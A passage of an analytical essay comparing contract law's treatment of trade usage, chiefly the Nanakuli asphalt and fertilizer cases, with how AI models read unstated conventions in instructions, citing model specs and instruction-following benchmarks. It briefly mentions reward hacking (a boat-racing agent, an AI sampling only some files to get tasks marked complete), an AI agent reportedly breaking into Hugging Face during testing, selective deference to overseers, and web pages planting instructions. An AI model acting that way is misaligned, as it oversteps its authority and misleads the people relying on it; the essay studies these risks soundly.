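2. "Neither party may rely on usage of trade, course of dealing or course of performance to explain, supplement or qualify this agreement."
3. "The price is Shell's posted price on the day of delivery, even for asphalt that Nanakuli has already bid or contracted to supply. Shell does not give price protection, whatever other suppliers do."

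The merger clause would not have excluded the usage of price protection. It is the same kind of clause as paragraph E, and both appeals decisions went against using such a clause to exclude a usage. The merger clause might have helped Shell exclude Lennox's account of the 1969 promise.

The general exclusion would probably have worked, though neither appeal court had such a clause to consider. The Fourth Circuit wanted a specific reference to usage, and the Ninth Circuit wanted a clear intent to contract without it. Clause 2 does both. A judge reluctant to apply the exclusion could cite *Pemberton* to require Shell to name the custom, but the bank's form in that case did not mention usage.

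Nanakuli could make a more troublesome argument from Kirst's point about printed clauses that a whole trade ignores. Suppose every asphalt supplier had clause 2 on its form but gave price protection anyway. A paver could then claim that the trade's usage is to disregard the exclusion. If courts accepted that claim easily, no one could exclude usage in general terms, so courts should require much stronger proof of such a usage than of an ordinary one.

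The clause on price protection is the safest of the three. A usage of holding the old price for committed work would contradict it completely, so the usage would fail even the Ninth Circuit's generous test. Johnson (2012), in *The Hierarchy That Wasn't There*, likewise summarizes the American rule as letting usage supplement or qualify a written agreement but not contradict it. Shell could have written such a clause. It would very likely have won the case if the announcement in its letter of November 1970 had been in the contract, but it sent the letter almost twenty months after signing.

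Even with clause 3, Nanakuli could have argued that Shell breached its duty of good faith. The Code does not let parties exclude that duty, though they may agree on standards for measuring it. Nanakuli's complaint that Shell raised the price by $32 without notice does not depend on price protection, and the clause does not deal with notice. If Shell had signed clause 3 and then held its price in 1970 and 1971 anyway, Nanakuli could also have claimed that Shell had waived the clause. Even a supplier with a well-drafted exclusion should therefore state, whenever it grants a concession, that the contract has not changed.

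### Usages a contract needs

The general exclusion, read literally, would remove far more than price protection. For example, the price of "$0.86 Per Unit" in Royster's contract is meaningless without fertilizer trade usage. The Seventh Circuit has suggested that in the steel industry a 36-inch specification may include 37-inch steel. In *Amerine National Corp. v. Denver Feed Co.* (1974), the Tenth Circuit accepted that a turkey seller's trade name covered any turkeys it sold, not just its own strain.

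A court would therefore probably read clause 2 as excluding duties and exceptions that come from the trade, but not the trade meanings of words. The parties can replace any one trade meaning with a definition of their own, for example by writing that a "unit" is 20 pounds of phosphate. But they can't exclude every trade meaning at once without replacing them, and the drafters reject in their comments the use of legal rules of construction as the replacement.

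The National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body, went further than most in restricting usage. Arbitrators in its own arbitration system sometimes noted that they could not consider a usage inconsistent with the contract's express terms. But the association also gave its members an extensive set of defined terms, which Kraus and Walt describe as derived entirely from common practice in the business. Members could do without arguments about usage because these definitions already recorded it.

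If a general exclusion doesn't cover the trade meanings of words, a party can try to present its usage as the meaning of a word or phrase. Smith described the price as "posted price as bid", and Nanakuli's lawyers could have claimed that this is what "posted price" means to a paver on Oahu. The Oregon court accepted a similar argument about "minimum 50% protein". The argument would be weaker in Nanakuli's case, because the contract also fixed the day of the price, and the suppliers' witnesses described what their companies did, not what a phrase meant. Still, a lawyer worried about one particular usage can avoid the argument by naming that usage in the exclusion.

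### Who should have to speak

The Code puts the burden of excluding a usage on the party who does not want it, and this can decide a case. The trial judge in Hawaii asked why, if price protection was so important, "wasn't it stated in the contract?" One could equally ask why Shell had not ruled it out. Royster had refused to write in a duty to match its competitors' prices, but the contract did not rule out such a duty. If a usage counted only when the contract mentioned it, Columbia's argument from custom would have failed immediately.

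Karl Llewellyn, the law professor most responsible for the Code's article on sales, wanted courts to interpret contracts in the light of commercial practice. The drafters' comments reject reading a commercial agreement with a "lay dictionary" or as a "conveyancer", a lawyer who drafts property deeds, would read it. One of the Code's stated purposes is to let commercial practices keep developing through custom and usage. Llewellyn's early drafts provided for a jury of merchants, who would have known the practices in question, but the final version dropped this idea. The Code therefore kept his approach to usage but left people who may know nothing about the trade to apply it.

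Kraus and Walt defend the Code by comparing two kinds of cost. Specification costs are what the parties spend on putting their wishes into words. Error costs are the losses from courts' mistakes and from the fear of them, for example when a company invests less in a deal because it can't predict how a court will read the contract. Other things being equal, the best rule has the lowest total. Parties learn from any rule that courts apply predictably, since a company that has lost a case over the meaning of a word will choose its words differently next time, so the rules should be compared by how cheaply they let parties get the contract they want.

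Kraus and Walt concede that courts will probably make more mistakes if they consider usage. A judge can get the meaning wrong under either approach, but one who considers usage can also choose the wrong trade. Kraus and Walt still expect the savings in drafting to outweigh the harm from these extra mistakes. Traders use the language of their trade without effort, and some of its implications occur to them only when something goes wrong. If courts ignored usage, the parties would have to find all these unspoken assumptions in advance and translate them into ordinary English. Gillette (2004) agrees that specification costs would be high under a plain-meaning rule. Kraus and Walt admit, however, that the choice depends on "competing empirical hunches".

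In 1985, Charles Goetz and Robert Scott raised a fundamental objection to careful negation. As Kraus and Walt summarize it, once courts have decided what a term means in a trade, they tend to keep that meaning even after the practice has changed. They also resist even clear attempts to contract out of it. If that is true, an exclusion clause is less useful than it seems, because the drafter has to write around an outdated meaning and still can't be sure that the court will respect the result. In *The Case for Formalism in Relational Contract*, Scott blames much of the risk of error on the tension between the parties' own terms and the default terms the law supplies.

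Kraus and Walt reply that judges could be just as stubborn under the opposite rule. If the parties wrote that their quantities were estimates, a judge attached to ordinary meaning might hold them to the figures anyway. This is a fair point, but it does not help a company that has bargained for an exclusion under the present rule, which has some reason to worry after *Pemberton*.

Alan Schwartz and Scott argue in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* that, for contracts between firms, the law should aim only at efficiency, meaning the largest total gain from the deal. On that premise, the case for relying mainly on the text is good. A firm with hundreds of contracts can tolerate some wrong readings if they favor each side about equally often, and relying on the text saves the cost of hearing witnesses on custom. Firms that want the custom can write it in. The difficulty, as Scott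 describes it in *Rethinking The Uniformity Norm In Commercial Law*, is that one goal of contract law seems to require courts to keep context out, but courts need context to learn about the commercial practice that good default terms have to come from.

The argument for enforcing only the written text fits Shell much better than Nanakuli. Shell could treat a mistaken verdict of $220,800 as a small cost of doing business. Nanakuli had one asphalt supplier and a few large government jobs, so it could not count on errors in its favor elsewhere to make up for a mistaken loss in this case.

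Ben-Shahar worried that sellers would be less flexible, granting fewer favors if those favors might later count against them. *More in Defense of U.C.C. Methodology*, which sets out to answer this objection, presents it as a claim about course of performance. The objection has less force against trade usage, because one seller's favor adds little to the evidence of what a whole trade does, and a strict seller may be bound anyway if its competitors are generous. If courts reliably enforced exclusion clauses, a seller could also be generous without creating a duty. That is a good reason for courts to enforce such clauses, and it is consistent with the Code's rule.

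A simpler objection is that the party who wants a usage always knows about it, while the party who would object may not. In *Foxco Industries v. Fabric World* (1979), the Fifth Circuit admitted a trade association's standards against a buyer who did not belong to the association and had never heard of the standards. Such a buyer cannot name a usage it doesn't know about, so its only protection is a general exclusion like clause 2, which works only if courts do not require the exclusion to name the custom.

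### A hundred contracts

To compare the two kinds of cost, suppose that 100 pairs of companies sign similar contracts. In 90 pairs, both companies want a certain trade usage to apply, and in the other ten, neither does. A clause saying whether the usage applies costs $200 to write. Two of the contracts end in court, where a wrong reading costs $500,000.

| | Parties must write the usage in | Parties must write the usage out |
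|---|---|---|
| Pairs who need a clause | 90 | 10 |
| Total drafting cost | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost of each percentage point of court error | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Requiring the parties to exclude the usage expressly saves $16,000 in drafting. If courts err 1.6 percentage points more often under that rule, the saving disappears, and at five points the rule loses $34,000 overall. Nobody can measure courts' mistakes that finely, although Bernstein concluded from her study of trade usage cases that the factual assumptions behind the Code's approach are highly questionable. The result also depends on the clause costing $200. If both sides' lawyers have to negotiate it and it costs $2,000, the saving is $160,000, and courts would have to err 16 points more often to cancel it.

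The example assumes that everyone remembers to write the clause they need. Suppose instead that one pair in ten forgets, and that a court then applies the default rule. Since each contract has a 2% chance of ending in court, a forgotten clause costs $10,000 on average. If the parties must write the usage in, nine pairs forget, for an expected loss of $90,000. If they must exclude it in writing, one pair forgets, and the expected loss is $10,000. The difference of $80,000 is five times the saving in drafting. The best argument for the Code's rule may therefore be that it gives most people the contract they wanted even when they forget to ask for it. But the strength of this argument depends on how many pairs want the usage. If only 60 do, the drafting saving falls to $4,000 and the benefit to forgetful parties to $20,000.

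Some other omissions favor the opposite rule. A large seller can print a clause once and use it in every contract, so its drafting cost may be close to zero. Trials about usage need more witnesses, and an extra $20,000 for each of the two trials would more than cancel the original saving. Parties also take likely court errors into account when they settle, so those errors affect more than two contracts. But $500,000 may overstate the waste, because most of a mistaken award passes from one party to the other. Their joint loss is mainly the planning and investment that the risk of a mistake discourages.

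The example also assumes that both companies in each pair want the same thing. In April 1970 Swanson, an asphalt manager at Shell in New York, wrote an internal memo weighing price protection, which assured Shell of sales to captive customers but depressed asphalt prices elsewhere. A seller with such mixed feelings might prefer to leave price protection unmentioned in the contract and decide later. *Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law*, a survey of the economic arguments, has sections on deterring opportunistic behavior and on court error.

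Requiring a written exclusion makes this harder, because the seller has to reveal its intentions before the buyer signs. Nanakuli could then have asked for a lower price in return for taking the risk. Under the opposite rule, Nanakuli would have had to raise the subject, and it had little reason to if it believed it was already protected. In the fertilizer case, by contrast, Columbia would have learned very little from a written exclusion after Royster refused to match competing offers.

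## How far an instruction to an AI resembles a written contract

Like two companies drafting a contract, a person who gives work to an AI system must choose whether to write everything down or leave some of it to convention, meaning an established practice of a field, firm or project that the instruction does not mention. A manager who asks for "last month's sales in a table" doesn't add that the firm subtracts returned goods, because everyone there does so. The manager is the AI's principal, the person or organization whose instructions an agent carries out.

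### The box carrier and the vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes the fullest comparison between contracts and the goals people give to AI. Economists call a contract complete if it fixes what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and they have long recognized that such contracts are normally impossible to write. The closest equivalent in AI is the reward function, which developers use to train a system. It assigns a value to each action the system might take in each situation, but it has gaps too. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score by circling the targets and never finished the race.

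Contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. People cannot foresee everything, and providing for what they do foresee takes time and money. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify the facts, just as a goal is useless in a reward function if nobody knows how to make a system learn it. Parties also leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate later or to let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so better engineering alone will not eliminate them.

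The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because it is rewarded for carrying boxes and not penalized for breaking things. A human worker with an equally short contract would walk around the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for it or fire her, and she would probably feel ashamed of breaking it. Her contract therefore has an implied term about vases, which she finds by asking what people around her would condemn. In a hard case she could consult a lawyer.

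Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can learn which actions a particular community would judge wrongful and count that judgment against taking them. They do not want developers to write a rule about vases into the robot, because the right answer varies. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or the patients might believe that breaking a sacred vase would anger the gods and delay their recovery. They offer the proposal as a conjecture and a research program, and they have no working system.

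The comparison gives only limited support for letting trade usage qualify a contract's express words. The box carrier's contract does not mention vases, so the implied term fills a gap, as the custom did in the Indiana beer case. The horse meat and asphalt contracts did address the disputed matter, so the courts had to decide whether usage could change what clear words required. Another of the paper's examples is closer to those cases. A promise to "deliver 100 pound of peas next Tuesday" states no exceptions, but the parties would not have meant it to apply after a hurricane destroyed the crop. The implied exception qualifies an express term, as price protection did in the asphalt case.

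Many conventions also have nothing to do with wrongdoing. A dealer who treated 49.5% protein as less than 50% would have misunderstood the trade's vocabulary, but nobody would have condemned him for it. So an AI that could predict what every community disapproves of might still get the sales table wrong.

Written instructions resemble contracts more closely than reward functions do. A reward function that omits a vase effectively gives it a value of zero, whereas an English instruction that omits it leaves its value unstated, and a reader who knows about vases can supply one. This difference matters more than it did in 2018 because people now mostly direct AI systems in ordinary language.

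John Nay, who works on law and AI, applied the argument to such instructions in *Law Informs Code* (2022). He proposed that AI systems learn from the law's methods of interpretation and its broad standards, which guide conduct in situations nobody foresaw. He preferred the standard of fiduciary duty, which requires someone like a trustee to act loyally and carefully for another person. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), he tested models on questions built from American court opinions about that duty. The best model answered 78% correctly, and a model from 2020 answered 27% correctly.

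A trustee is a better comparison for an AI agent than an asphalt seller like Shell, because a trustee has to put the beneficiary first, while Shell was entitled to prefer its own profits within the limits of the contract. Nay's test was easier than an agent's actual work, because a judge had already picked out the relevant facts in each opinion, and an agent has to notice them itself.

### What developers ask of their models

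Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want a different argument, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Claude should also respect implicit standards, such as staying in the programming language the user is already working in. These standards are the closest the document comes to trade usage, since a programmer would hardly think to state them.

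When it announced the constitution, Anthropic explained that rules can work badly if a model follows them too rigidly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps some absolute prohibitions for high-stakes behavior, but otherwise prefers to give Claude reasons. It also did not intend the constitution to be "a rigid legal document", and Karl Llewellyn might have said the same of the Code's article on sales.

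OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, asked models in its October 27, 2025 version to respect both the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions. OpenAI (2025) illustrated a misunderstanding with a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The Model Spec told models to consider which of their actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask when appropriate. It also let them disregard an instruction they suspected was a mistake. In a later explanation of the document, OpenAI said that a model working on its own should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

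The document ranks instructions by authority, and the two lowest levels are defaults that a user can change. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. Context can also override a "guideline", so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing. Trade usage is closer to a user-level default, because under the Code a party who wants to exclude a usage has to say so carefully. OpenAI's reason for having defaults also resembles the case for the Code's rule. Without them, a model would have to work out every answer from general principles, which would be impractical and would make its behavior harder for people to predict.

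OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, making mostly clarifications according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and reorganized it around five values on October 29. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, and OpenAI added a default about social norms. This is the most direct reference to convention in any version. Because it is a default, it can presumably be overridden.

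A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody foresaw, but OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants," because it puts its own judgment in place of the user's. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and summarizes the new advice on ambiguity, which is that the model should cover both readings if it can and check with the user if it expects them to regret the request.

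Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the worked examples in the new version:

| What the user said | What happens next | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop me ordering sweets on impulse | The user asks for a chocolate dessert | Ask once, then order if the user confirms |
| Stop me ordering sweets on impulse | The user wants cupcakes for a child's class | Order without asking |
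| Get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means | The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers | Admit failure and ask whether to pay |
| Book a business trip to London | The plan has a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline | Stay within both, even if exceeding them would help the user |

In the cupcake case, the model uses background knowledge to apply an instruction. The user asked it to stop only impulse orders, so it has to recognize that someone buying cupcakes for a child's class is probably not acting on impulse. In the airline case, "by any means" literally includes inventing a dead relative, but almost nobody who says it means that. This resembles *Pemberton*, in which a waiver of "all notices whatsoever" did not cover a notice that the trade customarily gave.

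OpenAI is stricter in the London trip example. The limit sets the scope of what the user has authorized, and the model may not exceed it even for the user's own good. A model following this rule would have trouble justifying a $4,020 booking by a convention that $4,020 counts as $4,000. The concern about scope is understandable after the events of 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the revision with the scrutiny that followed when an OpenAI agent being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

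Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance in difficult cases. That seems true of the airline fee example. Few people would defend lying about a death, and the example would be more useful if the user had asked the model to exaggerate a little, as many customers do. The two requests for sweets are better examples because the same instruction leads to different results.

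He also notes that OpenAI still relies mainly on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. The companies differ less in how they treat unstated conventions. Both want their models to use background knowledge the user did not supply, without rewriting the request. OpenAI tells users in more detail which defaults context can override and which need an explicit instruction to change, whereas Anthropic leaves more of that to Claude.

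AI companies have sometimes advised people who write instructions to state what they want explicitly rather than rely on the model to infer it. In its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned developers that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred intent more freely. Anthropic gave similar advice for its Claude 4 models that year. It said that developers who missed the extra features earlier models had added unasked should now request them.

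This is compatible with the demand for judgment, because a model can take wording seriously and still know why a user chose it. But a more literal model requires users to spell out more of what they want, much as the old plain-meaning rule required contract drafters to do. Kraus and Walt argued that parties can adapt to any rule if courts apply it predictably. Users have less chance to adapt, since a new model can change the rule for instructions written months earlier, as if a contract drafted under the Code were then read by the Virginia court of 1927.

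These documents describe what the developers want, but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

### Acting before anyone has judged

A court hears about a trade usage after a dispute has begun, from two sides that have had time to find witnesses. An AI agent usually has to decide whether a usage applies in the middle of its work, with nobody to argue the other side, based on its training and whatever files it can open.

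The parol evidence rule therefore has little use here. An AI has no separate jury to shield from earlier letters, and it has to read a document before it can decide to ignore it. Developers also want the AI to take earlier conversations into account. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October version has a new section on using context and memory, with an example about comparing job offers. If the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, the model may use that, as long as the user can see and correct the assumption. A court applying the parol evidence rule would be much more wary of an old remark left out of the final document.

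Admission of evidence still matters, but for a different reason. Strangers can write some of what an AI reads. Under the 2025 Model Spec, text from web pages and other tools has no authority of its own. That protects a model from a page that orders it to pay an invoice. It helps less when a supplier's page claims that customers in the industry always pay new suppliers in advance, because that claim is evidence of a convention rather than an order. In a trial, the other side could cross-examine whoever made the claim, whereas an AI that trusted the page would be taking the supplier's word for how its own customers behave.

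A lenient consistency test is also harder to defend for an AI than for a court. The Fourth Circuit asked only whether the fertilizer usage could reasonably be consistent with the contract, because a jury would still decide whether the usage existed. An AI that adopts a convention because some reasonable reading allows it acts without that second check. It should demand more than reasonable consistency before it acts on a convention that changes what the words require.

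The burden of proof also matters more for an AI, because it both proposes the convention and decides whether it exists, so it can easily mistake a common practice for a universal one. The advantage of courts is easy to exaggerate, though, since in most of Bernstein's cases the parties relied solely on their own side's testimony. An AI may well have read more about an industry than any juror, and it usually has no stake in the answer.

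An AI's mistakes can also be harder to reverse than a court's. A court that misreads a contract may order the wrong party to pay, but an appeal court can reverse the order. An AI that deletes files because it believes old projects are normally deleted after a year may cause a loss no one can repair. If it applies the wrong convention in a draft, the user can correct it in a minute. The meaning of a contract term doesn't depend on how serious an error would be, but an AI has good reason to want stronger evidence of a convention before taking an action it cannot undo.

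### One principal who can usually be asked

Once phosphate prices fell, Royster and Columbia wanted opposite things, and each had a reason to remember the trade's customs in its own favor. Much of the doctrine exists because of such conflicts of interest. The burden of proof makes it harder to rely on an invented custom, and the requirement of careful negation means that a party who dislikes a usage has to say so before signing.

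Unlike the parties to a contract, an AI and its principal are supposed to want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note this difference, and add that designers do not bargain with machines over rewards. But they also point out that once a system's reward differs from what people value, its interests conflict with theirs. For example, an AI that was rewarded in training for getting its tasks marked as complete may be too ready to find a convention that lets it test only a sample of the files it was told to test. So a convention that makes the AI's job easier calls for some of the suspicion that Royster had about Columbia's witnesses.

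The Code presumes that parties who say nothing about a usage accept it. That presumption is weaker for an instruction to an AI, because the AI can often ask its principal what they meant, and the principal usually has no reason to give a false answer. A court can't go back to the day of signing to ask the parties, and by the time of the trial neither side would give a disinterested answer.

But if the AI checks every convention, the principal ends up specifying everything after all, one question at a time. The principal may also be asleep while the AI works overnight. And the number of questions an AI asks is a poor sign that it has understood its job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a willingness to seek human input might show that an advanced AI shares its principal's goals, but they warn that the AI could ask only where it has little to lose and act alone where it disagrees.

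A principal can also change the instruction at any time. Columbia failed to persuade the Fourth Circuit that it could alter its contract unilaterally, but a user needs no one's consent. A later message normally replaces an earlier one, so there is no final writing to protect. The Code's ranking of evidence fits instructions better. The Code puts express terms above a course of dealing. Similarly, as Mowshowitz summarizes the new guidance on context, the model should use a person's history but not let it override the details of the present request.

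A user's past acceptance of an AI's work deserves less weight than past acceptance in a sale. Shell's managers knew that they had held the price for Nanakuli and what it cost them. A user who has accepted ten reports with rounded figures may never have noticed the rounding. If so, accepting them would not establish a course of performance under the Code, which requires the accepting party to know what was done.

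An AI often has more than one principal, which further complicates the comparison. OpenAI sets the outer limits, a developer configures a product within them, and a user gives instructions within the developer's limits. The user may never see what the developer wrote. In *Foxco*, the court allowed a buyer to be held to standards it had never heard of. A shopper is in much the same position if a shop's AI assistant has instructions that depart from usual customer service practice. Usual practice can't easily settle such a conflict by itself, because the developer may have written the instructions specifically to depart from it.

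Some conventions also protect people who give no instructions, such as the owner of the vase. Price protection existed for the paver's benefit, so the paver could give it up, but a client cannot in the same way release an accountant from a convention that protects the investors who read the accounts. The Code lets the contracting parties exclude almost any usage if their wording is specific enough. An explicit instruction should have less power to exclude a convention that protects outsiders.

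OpenAI moved somewhat the other way in October. It changed the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from a root-level rule, which no user can override, to a user-level one. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but it may make little practical difference, because the root-level prohibitions remain and a user who explicitly accepts the risk to a vase may own the vase.

### Users who don't belong to the trade

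Judge Hough treated a trader's silence about a usage as acceptance of it, which is reasonable for a coal dealer who knows the usage. But a person who has never heard of a convention won't mention it either, so their silence is not evidence of what they want.

Unusual wording is even harder to interpret. Suppose a publisher expects manuscripts to be double-spaced, and two people ask an AI to prepare one in single spacing. An experienced editor who asks for this has probably considered the convention and rejected it, so the request is as clear as one that explicitly rules out double spacing. A first-time novelist may not have considered the convention and may just like how single spacing looks. If the AI silently double-spaced both manuscripts, it would wrongly override the editor's choice. If it silently followed both requests, the publisher might reject the novelist's manuscript unread. The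 AI could follow the instruction and mention the publisher's rule.

In contract law, a party's ignorance of a usage raises a question of fairness, because the usage usually benefits the other side. The Code binds people who should have known of a usage, and Judge Kennedy wanted "clear notice" before a jury added a term like price protection. The novelist doesn't need this protection from the AI, which gains nothing from double spacing. A novice may even want an expert assistant to supply the convention, as a patient expects a doctor to follow medical practice without being told.

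But the novice cannot easily tell that the AI has applied a convention, or that it has picked the wrong one. In *Nanakuli*, the judge could limit the trade to asphaltic paving in Hawaii after hearing from both sides. An AI serves many trades and may know nothing about the user except one sentence. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI conceded that a model reached through a developer's software cannot know whether a separate user exists. Notice is therefore more important, but it can often come later. Shell needed to know about price protection before it signed, while a user can often learn of a convention from a line at the top of the finished work, as long as the result can still be changed.

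## What models do when convention and wording conflict

The editor's and the novelist's manuscripts illustrate two opposite errors. One is letting a habit override a deliberate instruction, and the other is following the words but missing a rule that anyone in the field would know. Researchers have measured both errors, but nearly always in separate tests. The results are easy to misread because a model that takes every instruction literally would do well on tests of the first error and badly on tests of the second.

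### Habits that override the wording

Early evidence of the first error came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) names a "strong prior" as one cause of such failures, meaning that a model relies on what it has memorized instead of following the instruction in its prompt. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that still larger models improved again on six of the eleven prize tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, performance did not keep falling with size on any of the tasks.

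*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same error in models trained as assistants. Training examples for these models usually include comments in code, present advice as a list and answer questions correctly. The paper's 1,012 test items, half in English and half in Chinese, are of eight types that reverse such standards. In one item, the model has to give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without separate paragraphs, numbering or bullets. In another, it has to answer ten easy questions and get only five right.

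OpenAI's o3 scored highest in English, with 75.7 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 73.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.6 and Claude 4 Opus 67.2, while the weakest of the 22 models, a small Qwen3, scored 30.4. Scores also varied by type of habit. Every model scored above 60 on leaving comments out of code, but scores for unusual formatting ranged from 16 to 73. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero in English on tasks that required deliberately wrong answers.

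Other AI models did the grading and, after some tuning, agreed with human experts 98% of the time. One published failure shows how much interpretation the grading still required. The prompt asked for at least 23 high-protein foods and told the model to "strictly avoid using bullet point format". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote a numbered list, which the graders counted as a failure. Most people would agree with them, since the user evidently wanted no list at all. But a numbered list has no bullet points, so the model may have read the instruction too literally, which is the opposite of the error the test was designed to find.

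Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their items have practical value, and compare them to IQ test questions. They also showed that the models were capable of complying, since four of five scored close to 90 or higher when they kept the best of 32 answers to each item. This does not help an ordinary user, who gets one answer and may not notice that it is wrong.

### Conditions that look like mistakes

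*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on familiar problems whose facts have been changed. Its 164 items are 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 variants of ten well-known puzzles. One item is based on Fibonacci's puzzle about how fast rabbits multiply, but the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, dismissed this reading as trivial, supposed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and solved the usual puzzle. In another item, a model read "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", took the sentence for a typing error, and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

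The researchers compared models with and without extended reasoning, and in most pairs the reasoning version did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 73% of the puzzles without extended thinking and 53% with it, though Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 66% either way. Some of these failures could be misreadings, so the researchers also calculated scores using only the attempts in which the model's early working showed that it had interpreted the changed condition correctly. On that measure, Claude scored 80% without extended thinking and 66% with it, so it sometimes interpreted the condition correctly and still gave the wrong answer.

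Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite effect, that thinking helps a model go against its habits. Both studies tested Qwen3-235B, though possibly in different releases, and its scores suggest how both findings could be right:

| Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| *Inverse IFEval*, all English items | 40.3 | 54.2 |
| *Inverse IFEval*, unusual formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| *Inverse IFEval*, flawed questions | 34.8 | 5.9 |
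| *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered puzzles | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered competition problems | 42.6 | 20.8 |

A model that thinks for longer can check its draft against a rule about format, but it also has more time to explain away an apparent mistake. Some of the flawed questions are multiple-choice problems with no correct option, and the model should point this out. On one of these, Claude 4 Opus correctly calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, saw that 75 was not an option, and chose 45. Neither study tested this explanation, but Jang and colleagues found that in wrong answers the reasoning drifted further toward the familiar solution as it went on.

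People often give an unusual instruction because they want the unusual part. A model that may disregard apparent mistakes, as OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed, therefore needs to be good at telling a mistake from a deliberate departure from convention.

Jang and colleagues tried two remedies on the smaller Qwen3-32B. Limiting its thinking to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) raised its score on the altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%. The best of three hints, which told the model that the question contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions, raised its score on the altered problems to 43% without lowering its score on the original ones. Telling the model that the odd condition is intentional therefore helps, but it still got more than half of the altered problems wrong. The researchers warn that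 results from mathematics and puzzles may not carry over to other work.

### Newer models and coding rules

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 coding jobs such as fixing a bug in a server. Each job came with 25 to 35 rules about matters like code style and the order of work. To find out what models do by habit, the researchers withheld a rule from some jobs and checked whether the models did what it required anyway. Without such evidence, they classified the rule by judgment.

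Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all the rules but 78.6% of those that went against habit. The other eleven models also did worse on rules against habit, with gaps ranging from 3.6 to 7.4 points. These figures understate the effect because the overall score includes the rules against habit, which supplied slightly more than half of the verdicts. The average gap between rules against habit and the remaining rules is about 12 points.

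Some gap is unavoidable, since a model that ignores a rule will still comply with it if the rule matches its habits. The score on rules that go against habit is therefore the better measure of whether an agent follows instructions, and even the best model broke more than a fifth of those rules. Another model, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, so the exact figures depend on its judgment.

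### Requirements the words leave out

To measure the second error, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 20 requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One travel requirement was to remind people going abroad about visas. Each prompt stated ten requirements, and the researchers checked how often the answers also met the other ten.

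Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini reliably met unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases, where "reliably" means in at least 98% of answers. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, like the visa reminder. This suggests that models may often miss trade conventions, since many of them, like price protection, are conditional.

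Writing everything down helps less than one might expect, because each clause added to a prompt makes the model more likely to miss the others. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o followed 85.0% of them, or about 16. Adding a clause to a prompt therefore has a drawback beyond those that Kraus and Walt compared.

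Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving out requirements that a model already met by default. One method searched for the best set of requirements to state, and another used feedback on every requirement to improve the wording. Together they raised Llama's compliance by an average of 4.8%. But what a model does by default can change without notice. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this.

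These requirements are weak proxies for conventions. GPT-4o extracted or proposed them, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three people considered important. That falls well short of the regularity the Code requires. A travel assistant that doesn't mention visas may be unhelpful, but this study does not show that the omission departs from travel agents' usual practice.

### Conventions in software projects

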